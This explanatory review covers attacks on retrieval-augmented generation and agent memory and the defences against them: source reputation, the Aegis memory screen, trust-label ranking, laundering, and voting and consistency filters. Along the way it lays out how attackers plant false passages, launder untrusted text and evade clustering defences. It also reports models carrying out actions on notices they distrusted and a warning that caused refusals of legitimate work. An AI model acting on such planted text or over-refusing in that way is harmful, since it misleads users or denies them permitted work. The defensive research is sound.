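An honest source whose reviews someone has falsified at rate e looks exactly the same to the system as a source that really publishes that much poison. In simulations of corrupted records, Kumar and Sahaym calculated how much falsification would make an honest source look worse than average. They also calculated how many bad marks in a row would cancel a long, spotless record:

| Share of poison the system expects | Share of falsified marks that costs an honest source its trust | Consecutive bad marks that cancel a spotless record |
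|---|---|---|
| 34.3% | 11.5% | 19 |
| 5% | 1.3% | 3 |

Bad marks lose weight more slowly than good ones, which makes a reputation harder to exploit but also lets false marks destroy an honest source's reputation more easily. If both lost weight equally fast, an honest source would keep its trust until 34.3 or 5 percent of its marks were false. Recovery is also slow, because a bad mark takes about 138 further reviews of that source to lose half its weight.

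The 19 marks can also help an attacker. Someone who has built up a spotless record can have 18 poisoned passages confirmed in a row before the source drops to average trust. Only reviewed passages count, so if few false answers lead to a review, the attacker could plant many more than 18.

These figures come from formulas and simulated records, not from attacks on a working system, and Kumar and Sahaym present them as properties of this particular rule. But the rule's sensitivity to the expected share of poison is a serious problem for a large corpus. If the system expected 50 poisoned passages in a million, one false mark would make a source with an otherwise spotless record look far worse than average. An operator would have to require several confirmed cases before lowering a source's standing, which would also let dishonest sources add more poisoned passages before they were penalized.

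A source can lose its reputation even without an attacker. If a guard counts each of its own blocks against the source, and the system expects 5 percent poison, a false-positive rate above 1.3 percent will eventually make honest sources look worse than average. The guard will then block them more often because of their reputation. An earlier version of Kumar and Sahaym's system measured reliability by the filter's own decisions, but they replaced this with reviews that do not depend on those decisions.

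## Why a false statement gives a text classifier little to detect, and what source labels add

A retrained filter could always learn something from spam, because spammers have to ask readers for what they want. Someone who plants a false fact in a retrieval corpus doesn't have to include a request that a classifier could learn to detect.

### What the attacker's text has to contain

In 2002 Graham called the message itself the spammers' "Achilles heel". They could get around any other barrier, but they still had to deliver a sales pitch, and a pitch differs from ordinary mail. In his collection, filtering on the word "click" alone would have caught 79.7 percent of spam and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of legitimate mail. A year later, about 95 percent of the spam he received contained a web address, and most of the rest asked for a reply by email. Graham thought filters should concentrate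 on the link, because it was the hardest part to change.

Spammers could tone down their sales pitch to get past a filter, and some soon sent little more than a bland sentence and a link. But bland messages persuade fewer people to buy, and a filter can still examine the linked site.

A poisoned passage only has to influence a generator, which usually has instructions to answer from the passages it receives. It doesn't have to persuade anyone to act. To change the date of a treaty in the answer, the attacker can give the wrong date in the same words that an honest source would use for the right one. Many public falsehoods are equally plain. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Belief* that only 2.1 percent of the false claims they collected from fact-checking archives directly asked the reader to do something, compared with all 50 of the scam text messages they sampled.

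Some planted texts must contain more than a false fact. Paid promotion has to name the client, so a guard could look for a name that suddenly appears in many articles. Planted instructions, which Tran and colleagues distinguish from misleading evidence, are easier to detect because they have to contain a command, much as spam contains a pitch.

### A screen that caught instructions but no false facts

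In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested both kinds of text on Aegis, an open-source program that stores memories for AI agents. Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs, which makes Aegis. An agent's memory resembles a small RAG corpus in that Aegis saves past conversations and other text, then retrieves the relevant pieces when the agent needs them.

The questions came from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which each answer is somewhere in about 50 past chat sessions. Aegis returned 15 memories per question, and a language model had to answer from them alone or say that it couldn't. For each of 120 questions, Karunanidhi had another model invent a plausible wrong answer and write three short exchanges asserting it in the question's wording. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but in a planted exchange the user asks how many there are and the assistant replies 15. The planted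 text contained no instructions, and Karunanidhi did not tune it to the retriever or the screen.

The 360 exchanges made up 1.2 percent of the stored memories but 20 percent of those retrieved, so all three reached the model for essentially every question. They cut accuracy from 85.0 to 30.0 percent. This drop is larger than the attack success rate because the model sometimes gave neither the right answer nor the false one.

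Before storing a memory, Aegis checks its format, searches it for secrets such as passwords and card numbers, and applies rules that look for injected instructions. It can then ask a language model to classify the text. This screen refused none of the 360 false memories. In an earlier run it had refused 109 of 124,462 genuine ones, because they seemed to contain passwords. It did much better against instructions:

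| Text | Flagged without the language model | Flagged with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions addressed directly to the model | 14.4% | 74.1% |
| Instructions hidden in content that an agent reads | 62.0% | 83.2% |
| Harmless sentences with suspicious words | 1.5% | 3.5% |

The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2 percent with a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent, but that lower rate is for the version without the language model. The detection rate also depended partly on what the test's attackers wanted to steal. Of the 208 hidden instructions that the full screen caught, 155 triggered the search for secrets because they contained strings that looked like passwords, and the rules written for injected instructions added no detections.

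Nothing in the screen checks for false statements, so it unsurprisingly caught none. The result shows that developers should not expect a good screen for injected instructions to protect against plain falsehoods, though it does not show that every other text classifier would fail too.

### Whether any text classifier could do better

Karunanidhi argues that telling a false assertion from a true one generally requires information from outside the text. For facts about one person or organisation, this is almost a matter of logic. "You have 15 playlists" is true in the memory of a user who has 15 and false in the memory of a user who doesn't. A classifier given only the sentence must treat both cases alike, however much training it has had. A classifier may have learned a public fact in training, since the fact is the same for everyone, but that knowledge still comes from outside the text and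 stops at a certain date.

Karunanidhi also says that no feature of wording, structure or style separates the planted memories from true ones, which goes too far. The three planted memories for each question repeated its wording and agreed with each other, and they scored 0.32 higher than the genuine evidence on similarity to the question. A guard that looked for overlap with the question, or for passages that are too much alike, might have caught many of them, but Karunanidhi tested no such guard. These traces would help only until the attacker removed them, as Kumar and Sahaym did by copying real passages and changing one fact.

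In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues tested whether a classifier can learn the style of falsehood. They used the detector from Grover, a language model built to write and recognise fake news, and trained it separately for each task. In one task, Grover answered questions about CNN articles, people marked the answers as true or false, and the detector had to distinguish the true answers from the false ones. In another, the researchers reversed statements in *New York Times* articles by adding or deleting "not" or "no".

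| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detect a single machine-written sentence in a human-written article | 95% |
| Tell false machine-written answers from true ones | 71% |
| Detect an article with two changed statements | 53% |
| Detect an article with ten changed statements | 65% |

The detector was far better at recognising machine writing than at recognising falsehood. Some of its 71 percent accuracy also came from length, because false answers tended to be longer. A classifier that used only length scored 56 percent, compared with 51 percent for always guessing the more common label. When the researchers limited the test to short false answers, the detector's accuracy fell to 62 percent. Classifiers have improved greatly since 2019, but an article with one reversed statement still has almost the same style as the original.

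### Whether mass-produced falsehoods share a style

An attacker who plants thousands of passages will probably have one model write them all, which may give them a common style. Kanaan and colleagues asked two models for misleading and neutral paragraphs on the same subjects. The misleading paragraphs averaged 0.90 to 1.68 vague expressions, such as "many residents" or "some experts", depending on the subject and model, while the neutral paragraphs contained none.

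This seems to be a sign that someone asked for a misleading text rather than a sign that the text is false. In the researchers' main collection, which they also produced by asking models for misinformation, two people checked 150 texts and judged 114 to be true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. A poisoned passage has to supply a specific answer, which leaves less room for vagueness, and the attacker can ask the model to be precise.

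Machine authorship is an even worse guide to whether a text is false. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that fake news detectors tend to classify machine-written text as fake whether or not it is true. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) notes that they do this even with real news that a model has paraphrased. Yet a machine paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation, as *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) points out. A classifier that learned to treat machine authorship as a sign of falsehood would block accurate summaries and help pages written by a model, and it would miss falsehoods written by people.

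Spam filters benefited from spammers repeating their pitches, but false claims seldom recur. Kanaan and colleagues compared 4,298 claims from 2023 with 5,090 from 2024 in a fact-checking archive. Depending on the subject, only 1 to 5 percent of the 2024 claims were worded even loosely like any 2023 claim. Some general patterns did recur. Claims that a picture or video showed a certain event made up 12.3 percent of the total in 2023 and 14.9 percent in 2024. But true statements can follow the same pattern, so a guard classifier could not block a passage for that alone.

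### Checking claims against outside knowledge

A guard could check claims against other sources instead of judging their style. Schuster and colleagues gave about 100 examples from the question-answering task to two volunteers and measured their performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. The volunteer who had only the text scored 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71, and the one who could consult other sources scored 0.84. Each condition had only one volunteer, so some of the difference may come from the volunteers themselves, but it is in the direction expected if outside information helps.

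Checking a statement requires a source that the attacker has not altered. Karunanidhi objects that a screen already holding the answer would make the memory unnecessary. This objection is persuasive for an agent's private memories, but less so for a company that keeps a small set of verified records alongside a large internal wiki. A guard could check the wiki against the records where they cover the same facts, though the rest of the wiki would remain unchecked.

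A language model's own knowledge covers far more subjects. Kanaan and colleagues had three models rate the credibility of 490 false claims from fact-checking sites and 466 news items from the Associated Press and NPR, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average ratings ranged from 2.67 to 3.56 for the false claims and from 4.76 to 5.74 for the news. The researchers suspect that some of this gap arose because the models recognised familiar claims or phrasing instead of evaluating the claims. News-agency prose also reads differently from a rumour, but an attacker can write a poisoned passage in the style of an encyclopedia.

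A model's knowledge is also weakest where RAG is most useful. Kanaan and colleagues cite earlier research that found models are more easily misled about events after their training and may accept a false premise even when they have the relevant knowledge. A guard that rejected every document contradicting the model's knowledge would block genuine updates as well as false ones.

Even when a model rates a statement as untrustworthy, it may still act on it. Kanaan and colleagues tested five models on 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and changed schedules. Each model rated a notice's credibility, then received a user's request to act on it. The models carried out the harmful action for between 27 and 99 percent of the notices they had rated 3 or lower. When the user instead forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it, the overall rate for distrusted notices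 fell from 67 to 27 percent. The direct request therefore explains much of the problem, but not all of it. An operator who wants to use a model's credibility ratings should have the guard remove low-rated passages, because the generator may not follow its own rating.

Asking for a rating made the models more careful, and harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average without that step. A general warning about misinformation also helped four of the five models, but it made some of them refuse legitimate work. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the warning cut harmful actions from 29 to 7 percent, but it also cut correct actions on genuine notices from 89 to 48 percent.

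There is less evidence about what a model does when it receives a true and a false version together, but one of Karunanidhi's later tests provides some. The retriever returned true evidence for 119 of 120 questions, but it also returned planted memories, and the model answered only 31.7 percent of the questions correctly. The model could not have known from its training how many playlists a stranger had, and a later conversation that contradicted an earlier one might have been an honest correction. It needed some other reason to prefer one version, which the source of each memory could have provided.

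### Ranking memories by their source

A mail server can use the sender's reputation whatever a message says. Aegis similarly records provenance, meaning the channel through which each memory arrived, and uses it to rank memories. The relevant part of its formula is

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

where wₛ and wₜ are weights that the operator sets. Trust is 0 for untrusted channels, such as web pages and the output of tools, and 0.7 for ordinary conversations with the user. A trusted memory therefore outranks an untrusted one, other things being equal, unless the untrusted one's lead in similarity is greater than

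0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

The default weights were 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, so the label could outweigh a lead of 0.175. But the planted memories had gained 0.32 by repeating the question's wording. Karunanidhi then raised the weight of trust to 0.35 and lowered that of similarity to 0.45:

| | No source ranking | Default weights | More weight on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in similarity that the label can outweigh | 0 | 0.175 | 0.544 |
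| Accuracy | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Questions for which a poisoned memory ranked first | 100% | 87% | 2% |
| Poisoned share of retrieved memories | 20.0% | 20.0% | 8.8% |

The default weights moved a trusted memory into first place for 13 percent of the questions, but all the poison still reached the model, and the change in accuracy was well within the range expected by chance. Karunanidhi deserves credit for reporting this failure of the company's own product and for giving the calculation that would have predicted it.

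In this test only the poison had an untrusted label, so the label identified it perfectly. Karunanidhi therefore built two more realistic collections. In one, about 19 percent of the memories were harmless text with an untrusted label, and another 1.2 percent were poison. The other had no poison, but the memories containing the true answers had come through untrusted channels.

| Collection | Accuracy without source ranking | With more weight on trust |
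|---|---|---|
| Poison among mostly harmless untrusted text | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No poison, but true evidence from untrusted sources | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0 percent accuracy came from a favourable test. The harmless untrusted text never contained an answer, so ranking it lower removed distractions without losing any answers. Karunanidhi thinks this accounts for part of the improvement, but it may not explain why accuracy was so much higher than the 47.5 percent in the original test. The mixed collection had fewer trusted memories to compete with the poison, so if anything the poison should have been easier to retrieve.

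The scoring weights explain the collapse to 4.2 percent. With the larger weight, an untrusted memory starts 0.245 points behind, and similarity can contribute at most 0.45. An untrusted memory with a perfect similarity of 1 would therefore rank below a trusted one with a similarity of 0.46. Each question had about 250 memories, enough of them moderately similar to fill all 15 places, so no true evidence reached the model for any question. The model usually responded that it lacked the information, which is better than giving a false answer. But an attacker could suppress genuine text by routing it through an untrusted channel, and a careless operator could do the same by labelling a good source too cautiously.

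Few systems would receive all their evidence from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be roughly proportional, so a system with untrusted evidence for 10 percent of its questions would lose about 10 percent of its answers. The share of questions with untrusted evidence could be high for many public corpora, because anyone can edit the pages that contain the answers.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, since any weight large enough to stop the poison would also exclude honest untrusted text. This is plausible but goes beyond the tests, which covered only two settings of the weights. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many retrieved places untrusted text may take, but has not built such a system. The limit would have to be strict, because the poisoned memories caused their original damage from three of the 15 places. Even under a strict limit, if poisoned memories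 filled the places open to untrusted text, honest untrusted evidence would still be excluded.

### How a label can be laundered

These experiments assume that an attacker cannot change a label. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes "laundering", in which untrusted text comes to be treated as trusted. Suppose an agent reads a web page with an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups, and summarises the page in a note. Weeks later a user asks about backups, and the agent retrieves what appears to be its own note and sends the list. The attacker can also get a trusted tool to return the planted text, or plant several copies that seem to confirm each other.

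Laundering can also happen without an attacker. According to *silence is endorsement*, AI agents that hand work to one another can pass on a claim that an action is authorised while weakening or dropping the warning that nobody has verified it.

Louck built a small formal model of an agent's memory, with three memory items and at most two sessions, and used a program to check every state it could reach. The security requirement was that no untrusted item may cause a consequential action, such as a payment, unless two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that particular action. The program established three results for this model:

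- If the system decides by an item's content, or by a record of descent that rewriting can break, an attacker can violate the requirement. Saving an untrusted text, paraphrasing it and acting on the paraphrase is enough.
- If the system does not fix each item's origin when it is written, an attacker can also violate the requirement.
- If the system fixes the origin, passes an untrusted label on to everything derived from the item, and demands the required support before acting, no violation occurs in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

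Louck extends the third result towards larger memories with an argument that is partly machine-checked and partly done by hand. All of it depends on the system correctly identifying the original channel.

In tests with eight language models, laundered attacks succeeded 68 percent of the time against a defence that scored how trustworthy an item's content seemed, and 47 percent against one that traced what the item was derived from. None succeeded against Louck's system, largely because it forbids the event that counts as a successful attack. The system also allowed every legitimate action that had enough trusted support, which is a more informative result. Removing the rule that lets trusted sources vouch for outside information cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 96 to 77 percent. The system's weak point is its reliance on those sources being independent. When an attacker controlled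 two independent sources, attacks succeeded 67 percent of the time.

The guarantee does not cover false answers. It works when the attacker needs an action, such as a payment or an email, because the system can check the recipient before anything happens. Such an attack resembles spam that needs its link. A wrong date in an answer involves no action to check, and Louck found that untrusted memories still often biased answers under every defence tested, including the new one. For false answers, the system can only show users where the information came from.

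If Aegis or a similar program labelled an agent's summaries as trusted, laundering would make source ranking harmful. A false claim copied from a web page into a summary would gain 0.245 points over an accurate web page under Karunanidhi's larger weight. Louck's rule prevents this by giving the summary the label of its least trusted source. But an agent that reads the web all day would then produce mostly untrusted summaries, including accurate ones, and the larger weight would push them out of its answers.

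## Combining sources so that a few false passages do not decide the answer

A false passage that gets past the guard may still fail to change the answer. A mail filter judges each message alone, and the recipient gets every spam message it misses. A generator writes one answer from several passages, so accurate passages can outweigh a planted one. How often they do depends partly on how the system combines the passages, which the operator can control.

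### A vote over five passages

Suppose a user asks for the year of a treaty and the retriever returns five passages. Instead of giving the generator all five at once, the system asks the question five times, with one passage each time, and returns the most common answer. A passage that doesn't mention the year casts no vote. The table gives the votes for the right year, then those for the attacker's year:

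| Planted passages | Every honest passage gives the year | Only two honest passages give it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–1, right | 2–1, right |
| 2 | 3–2, right | 2–2, tie |
| 3 | 2–3, wrong | 2–3, wrong |

Each planted passage affects only its own vote, however persuasive it is. When a generator reads all the passages together, a planted passage framed as a correction can make it discount the genuine ones, but here the generator reads each passage separately. The right answer is certain to win if its lead among the votes from genuine passages is larger than the number of planted passages.

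### RobustRAG and its guarantee

Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, where "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a system called RobustRAG that counts keywords instead:

1. The generator answers from each passage separately, or replies "I don't know".
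2. The system ignores the "I don't know" replies and counts how many of the other answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer adds nothing.
3. It keeps the keywords whose counts reach a threshold.
4. The generator answers the question again from those keywords alone, without seeing any passage.

For short answers, the threshold was

min( 0.2 × n, 3 )

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. If all ten passages do, a keyword has to appear in two answers, so a word that comes from a single planted passage drops out. If only five do, one appearance is enough. The planted word then reaches the last step, and the generator may choose it.

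A second version, for longer texts, combines the passages one word at a time. It runs the generator on each passage separately and adds up the probabilities assigned to each possible next word. One planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

To establish a guarantee for a test question, Xiang and colleagues work out every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to survive, then run the last step on each set. If every resulting answer is correct, no attacker limited to the assumed number of passages can make the system fail on that question. This holds whatever the planted passages contain, wherever they rank, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that pass.

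With one planted passage among ten, certified accuracy for the small model Mistral-7B was 71 percent on multiple-choice news questions and 38 percent on the same kind of question with short written answers. It fell to zero with five planted passages. Calculating certified accuracy requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so it can be used to rate a system on a test set but not to certify an answer to a live question.

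RobustRAG did much better against an actual attack than its certified figure. One planted false passage reduced an ordinary system's accuracy on the written news questions from 69 to 16 percent, while RobustRAG with keywords scored 72 percent under the same attack. However, Kumar and Sahaym found that the test's planted passages repeated the false text five to ten times. Repetition can sway a generator that reads all the passages together, but it adds no votes in RobustRAG, so the comparison probably overstates RobustRAG's advantage.

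These results are from 2024 and used models that are now old, but newer work on guarantees still often assumes very few planted passages. For example, *PRA-RAG* (2026), which combines numerical representations of small groups of passages instead of counting keywords, plants one passage among eight in its default test.

### When planted passages fill the retrieved set

PoisonedRAG plants five passages for a retriever that returns five, so a vote would usually count only planted passages. If the retriever returned ten passages, the best possible result would be a 5–5 tie. With eleven, the right answer could win 6–5, but only if all six of the others contained it.

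Most retrieved passages don't contain the answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) found the correct answer in only 31 percent of the Google results it collected for Natural Questions, and in 19 and 26 percent for two other question sets. At 31 percent, getting six correct votes would take about 20 honest passages, or 25 in total with the five false ones. These results were short extracts that Google often cuts off, so full pages would contain the answer more often. But lower-ranked passages tend to be less useful, and Xiang and colleagues saw little improvement beyond ten passages. An attacker can also plant more passages if the system retrieves more.

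Tran and colleagues suggest that attacks on a single question may weaken as the retriever returns more clean evidence. But more evidence helps little if the generator reads it all at once. *GuardRAG* reports a test with three planted passages in which retrieving ten passages instead of five reduced the attack success rate only from 76 to 74 percent.

### Keeping the largest consistent set

ReliabilityRAG, built by Shen and colleagues, also begins by answering from each passage separately. A small model trained to recognise contradictions then compares every pair of answers. The system keeps the largest set of passages in which no two answers conflict and gives those passages to the generator. If passages 1, 2 and 4 date a treaty to 1648 while 3 and 5 date it to 1658, it keeps 1, 2 and 4.

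When two sets are equally large, the system picks the one with higher-ranked passages, on the grounds that an attacker will find it hard to reach the top of search results. With up to 20 passages, it can check every possible set (about a million at most) in milliseconds. With 50 passages, it draws 20 samples of two passages each, favouring high-ranked ones, and compares the resulting answers.

Shen and colleagues compared this system with RobustRAG and with InstructRAG, which has the generator explain how the passages bear on the question before it answers. InstructRAG's purpose is to cope with irrelevant passages, not malicious ones. The table gives accuracy on 100 news questions, using Mistral-7B and ten retrieved passages, one of them planted:

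| System | No attack | Planted passage ranked first | Planted passage ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 64% | 43% | 17% |
| InstructRAG | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When the planted passage ranked first, ReliabilityRAG's advantage over the ordinary system depended more on the questions than on the model. With the stronger GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG scored 70 percent on the same news questions, while the ordinary system scored 45 percent. On Natural Questions, with the same model, they scored 64.2 percent and 58.6 percent, respectively.

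The table also shows RobustRAG losing eight percentage points without any attack, whereas Xiang and colleagues found a two-point gain for the keyword version on news questions with a similar model. Xiang and colleagues counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, while Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each response. GPT-4o's stricter scoring may explain some of the difference. Keywords also lose detail in longer answers. In a test of writing short biographies, the ordinary system scored 72.9 out of 100, RobustRAG 58.6 and ReliabilityRAG 73.5.

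ReliabilityRAG also has a guarantee, but it depends on the accuracy of the model that detects contradictions. If that model makes no mistakes, the honest answers all agree, and fewer than half of the passages are planted, the largest consistent set contains exactly the honest passages. Shen and colleagues also prove that, when the model does make mistakes, the chance of keeping a planted passage shrinks rapidly as the number of passages grows, provided that at most a fifth of them are planted and the error rates stay within certain limits.

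Those limits are demanding. With m honest passages, the model must report false contradictions in fewer than 1 in 2m pairs of honest answers, which is 6.25 percent for eight passages and 3.1 percent for sixteen. The proof also assumes that the model's errors are independent. This is doubtful, because if a false answer's wording makes the model miss its contradiction with one honest answer, the model will probably also miss its contradiction with other honest answers that mean the same thing.

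Shen and colleagues tried such wording. Their attacker planted a passage that gave the answer as "A or B", where A is the right answer and B the false one, because the model rarely treats this as contradicting A. When the planted passage ranked first of 50, the system kept it for 72.4 percent of questions, compared with 61.4 percent under the ordinary attack. But accuracy did not fall (57.8 percent, compared with 55.2 percent), because a generator that reads "A or B" beside several passages supporting A usually chooses A.

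They did not test a passage that gives a harmless answer when read alone and a false one when read with others. Zhang and colleagues exploit a similar gap by splitting a false claim between two passages. Neither passage contradicts the honest ones by itself, and the attack still succeeded on most questions when a filter kept only the largest set of consistent passages. As a defence, Zhang and colleagues propose isolating the passages so that the generator cannot combine the two halves.

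ReliabilityRAG also weakens as planted passages approach half of the total. In one test, Shen and colleagues replaced the four lowest-ranked of ten passages with malicious instructions. They had edited the data so that every honest passage contained the answer, yet accuracy was about 52 percent, compared with 26 percent for RobustRAG. When Kumar and Sahaym reimplemented the contradiction check, it wrongly blocked 42 percent of clean passages. Their main attack usually planted half of the passages, so the planted ones may often have formed the largest consistent set.

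### Removing the group that agrees most closely

GuardRAG treats agreement in the opposite way. ReliabilityRAG trusts the largest group of passages that agree, whereas GuardRAG removes a group that is suspiciously alike, as some earlier filters do. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and drops near-duplicates. It then groups passages with similar vectors, using a distance limit that it sets separately for each question. Among groups of at least three, it removes the one with the highest value of

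similarity to the question × log( size + 1 ) × compactness

where a group is more compact if its passages lie closer to their common centre.

The paper compares the defences on PoisonedRAG's passages, with either three or five planted in a pool of ten. These results are for Natural Questions with Llama-2-13B, an older open model. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then accuracy:

| Defence | Three planted | Five planted |
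|---|---|---|
| None | 68% / 36% | 80% / 27% |
| InstructRAG | 34% / 52% | 80% / 12% |
| RobustRAG | 30% / 70% | 76% / 34% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 14% / 76% | 30% / 66% |
| GuardRAG | 4% / 88% | 2% / 86% |

RobustRAG helped considerably against three planted passages but hardly at all against five, as expected from the voting example. GuardRAG did well against both because five passages written with the same prompt are easy to group. The larger pool also helped. In a test on HotpotQA with three planted passages, filtering a pool of five passages reduced the attack success rate to 8 percent but left accuracy at 60 percent, since few legitimate passages remained. With a pool of ten, accuracy rose to 86 percent.

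An attacker who knows about the grouping can weaken it. Splitting five planted passages into two different-looking groups, of three and two, succeeded on only 6 percent of questions. A stronger attacker wrote 15 candidate passages and used GuardRAG's output to choose five that were less alike. That attack succeeded on 23 percent of questions, compared with 77 percent without a defence, and accuracy was 64 percent.

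Honest passages that agree closely are a more serious problem for GuardRAG. When the researchers added reworded versions of correct passages and planted no false ones, it removed 35.6 percent of the honest passages, and accuracy fell from 90 to 72 percent. On a question about which county a Pennsylvania town belongs to, it grouped five planted passages with four honest ones and deleted all nine. The generator still answered correctly, though the only passage left was irrelevant.

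The method also works poorly against a single planted passage. It never removes a group smaller than three, but it always removes one group if any has three or more passages. If three honest passages agree closely and one planted passage contradicts them, GuardRAG will delete the honest three and keep the planted one, whereas a vote would have favored the honest answer.

### What these methods cost

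RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG need one call to the generator per passage or group of passages, plus a final one. The calls are short and can run in parallel, so RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. ReliabilityRAG increased the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with Mistral-7B on a data-centre processor. The GuardRAG paper reports 11 to 12 seconds for both systems on two consumer graphics cards, and 7.7 seconds for GuardRAG, which makes no extra calls. The delay therefore depends greatly on hardware and implementation.

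Answering from each passage separately also fails when a question requires combining several passages. If one passage gives the length of one film and another gives the length of a second, the model can't tell from either alone which film is longer, so it answers "I don't know" each time. The isolation that causes this failure also stops a claim split between two passages. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage could answer. They suggest breaking a complex question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each. Putting several passages in each group also helps, and groups of three removed a seven-point loss of accuracy in one of their tests. But ten passages then make only four groups, and one planted passage can corrupt a whole group.

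A company may record a refund rule on only one page, in which case one planted passage ties the vote and two win it. Xiang and colleagues regard this as a limit on any method that relies on the passages alone, since even a person could not tell which was right. A vote can also reject a genuine correction. If one page reports that a rule changed yesterday and four older pages give the previous rule, the vote returns the old one. To avoid this, an operator would need to give reliable recent sources more weight, which requires trustworthy dates and source labels.

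A disputed question has no single right answer, so genuine passages can contradict one another. ReliabilityRAG then keeps the largest set of consistent passages, or the higher-ranked set in a tie, so it may leave out a legitimate view. Shen and colleagues suggest that a system could detect several such sets and present the view in each.

All vote counts assume the voters are independent. Someone who publishes the same claim under many names gets many votes, and the agreement between the resulting passages makes the claim look better supported. An operator could allow one vote per source, but opening accounts on several sites is easy. The seller whom Liu and colleagues hired posted on five sites, so a limit of one vote per site would still have given that seller five votes.
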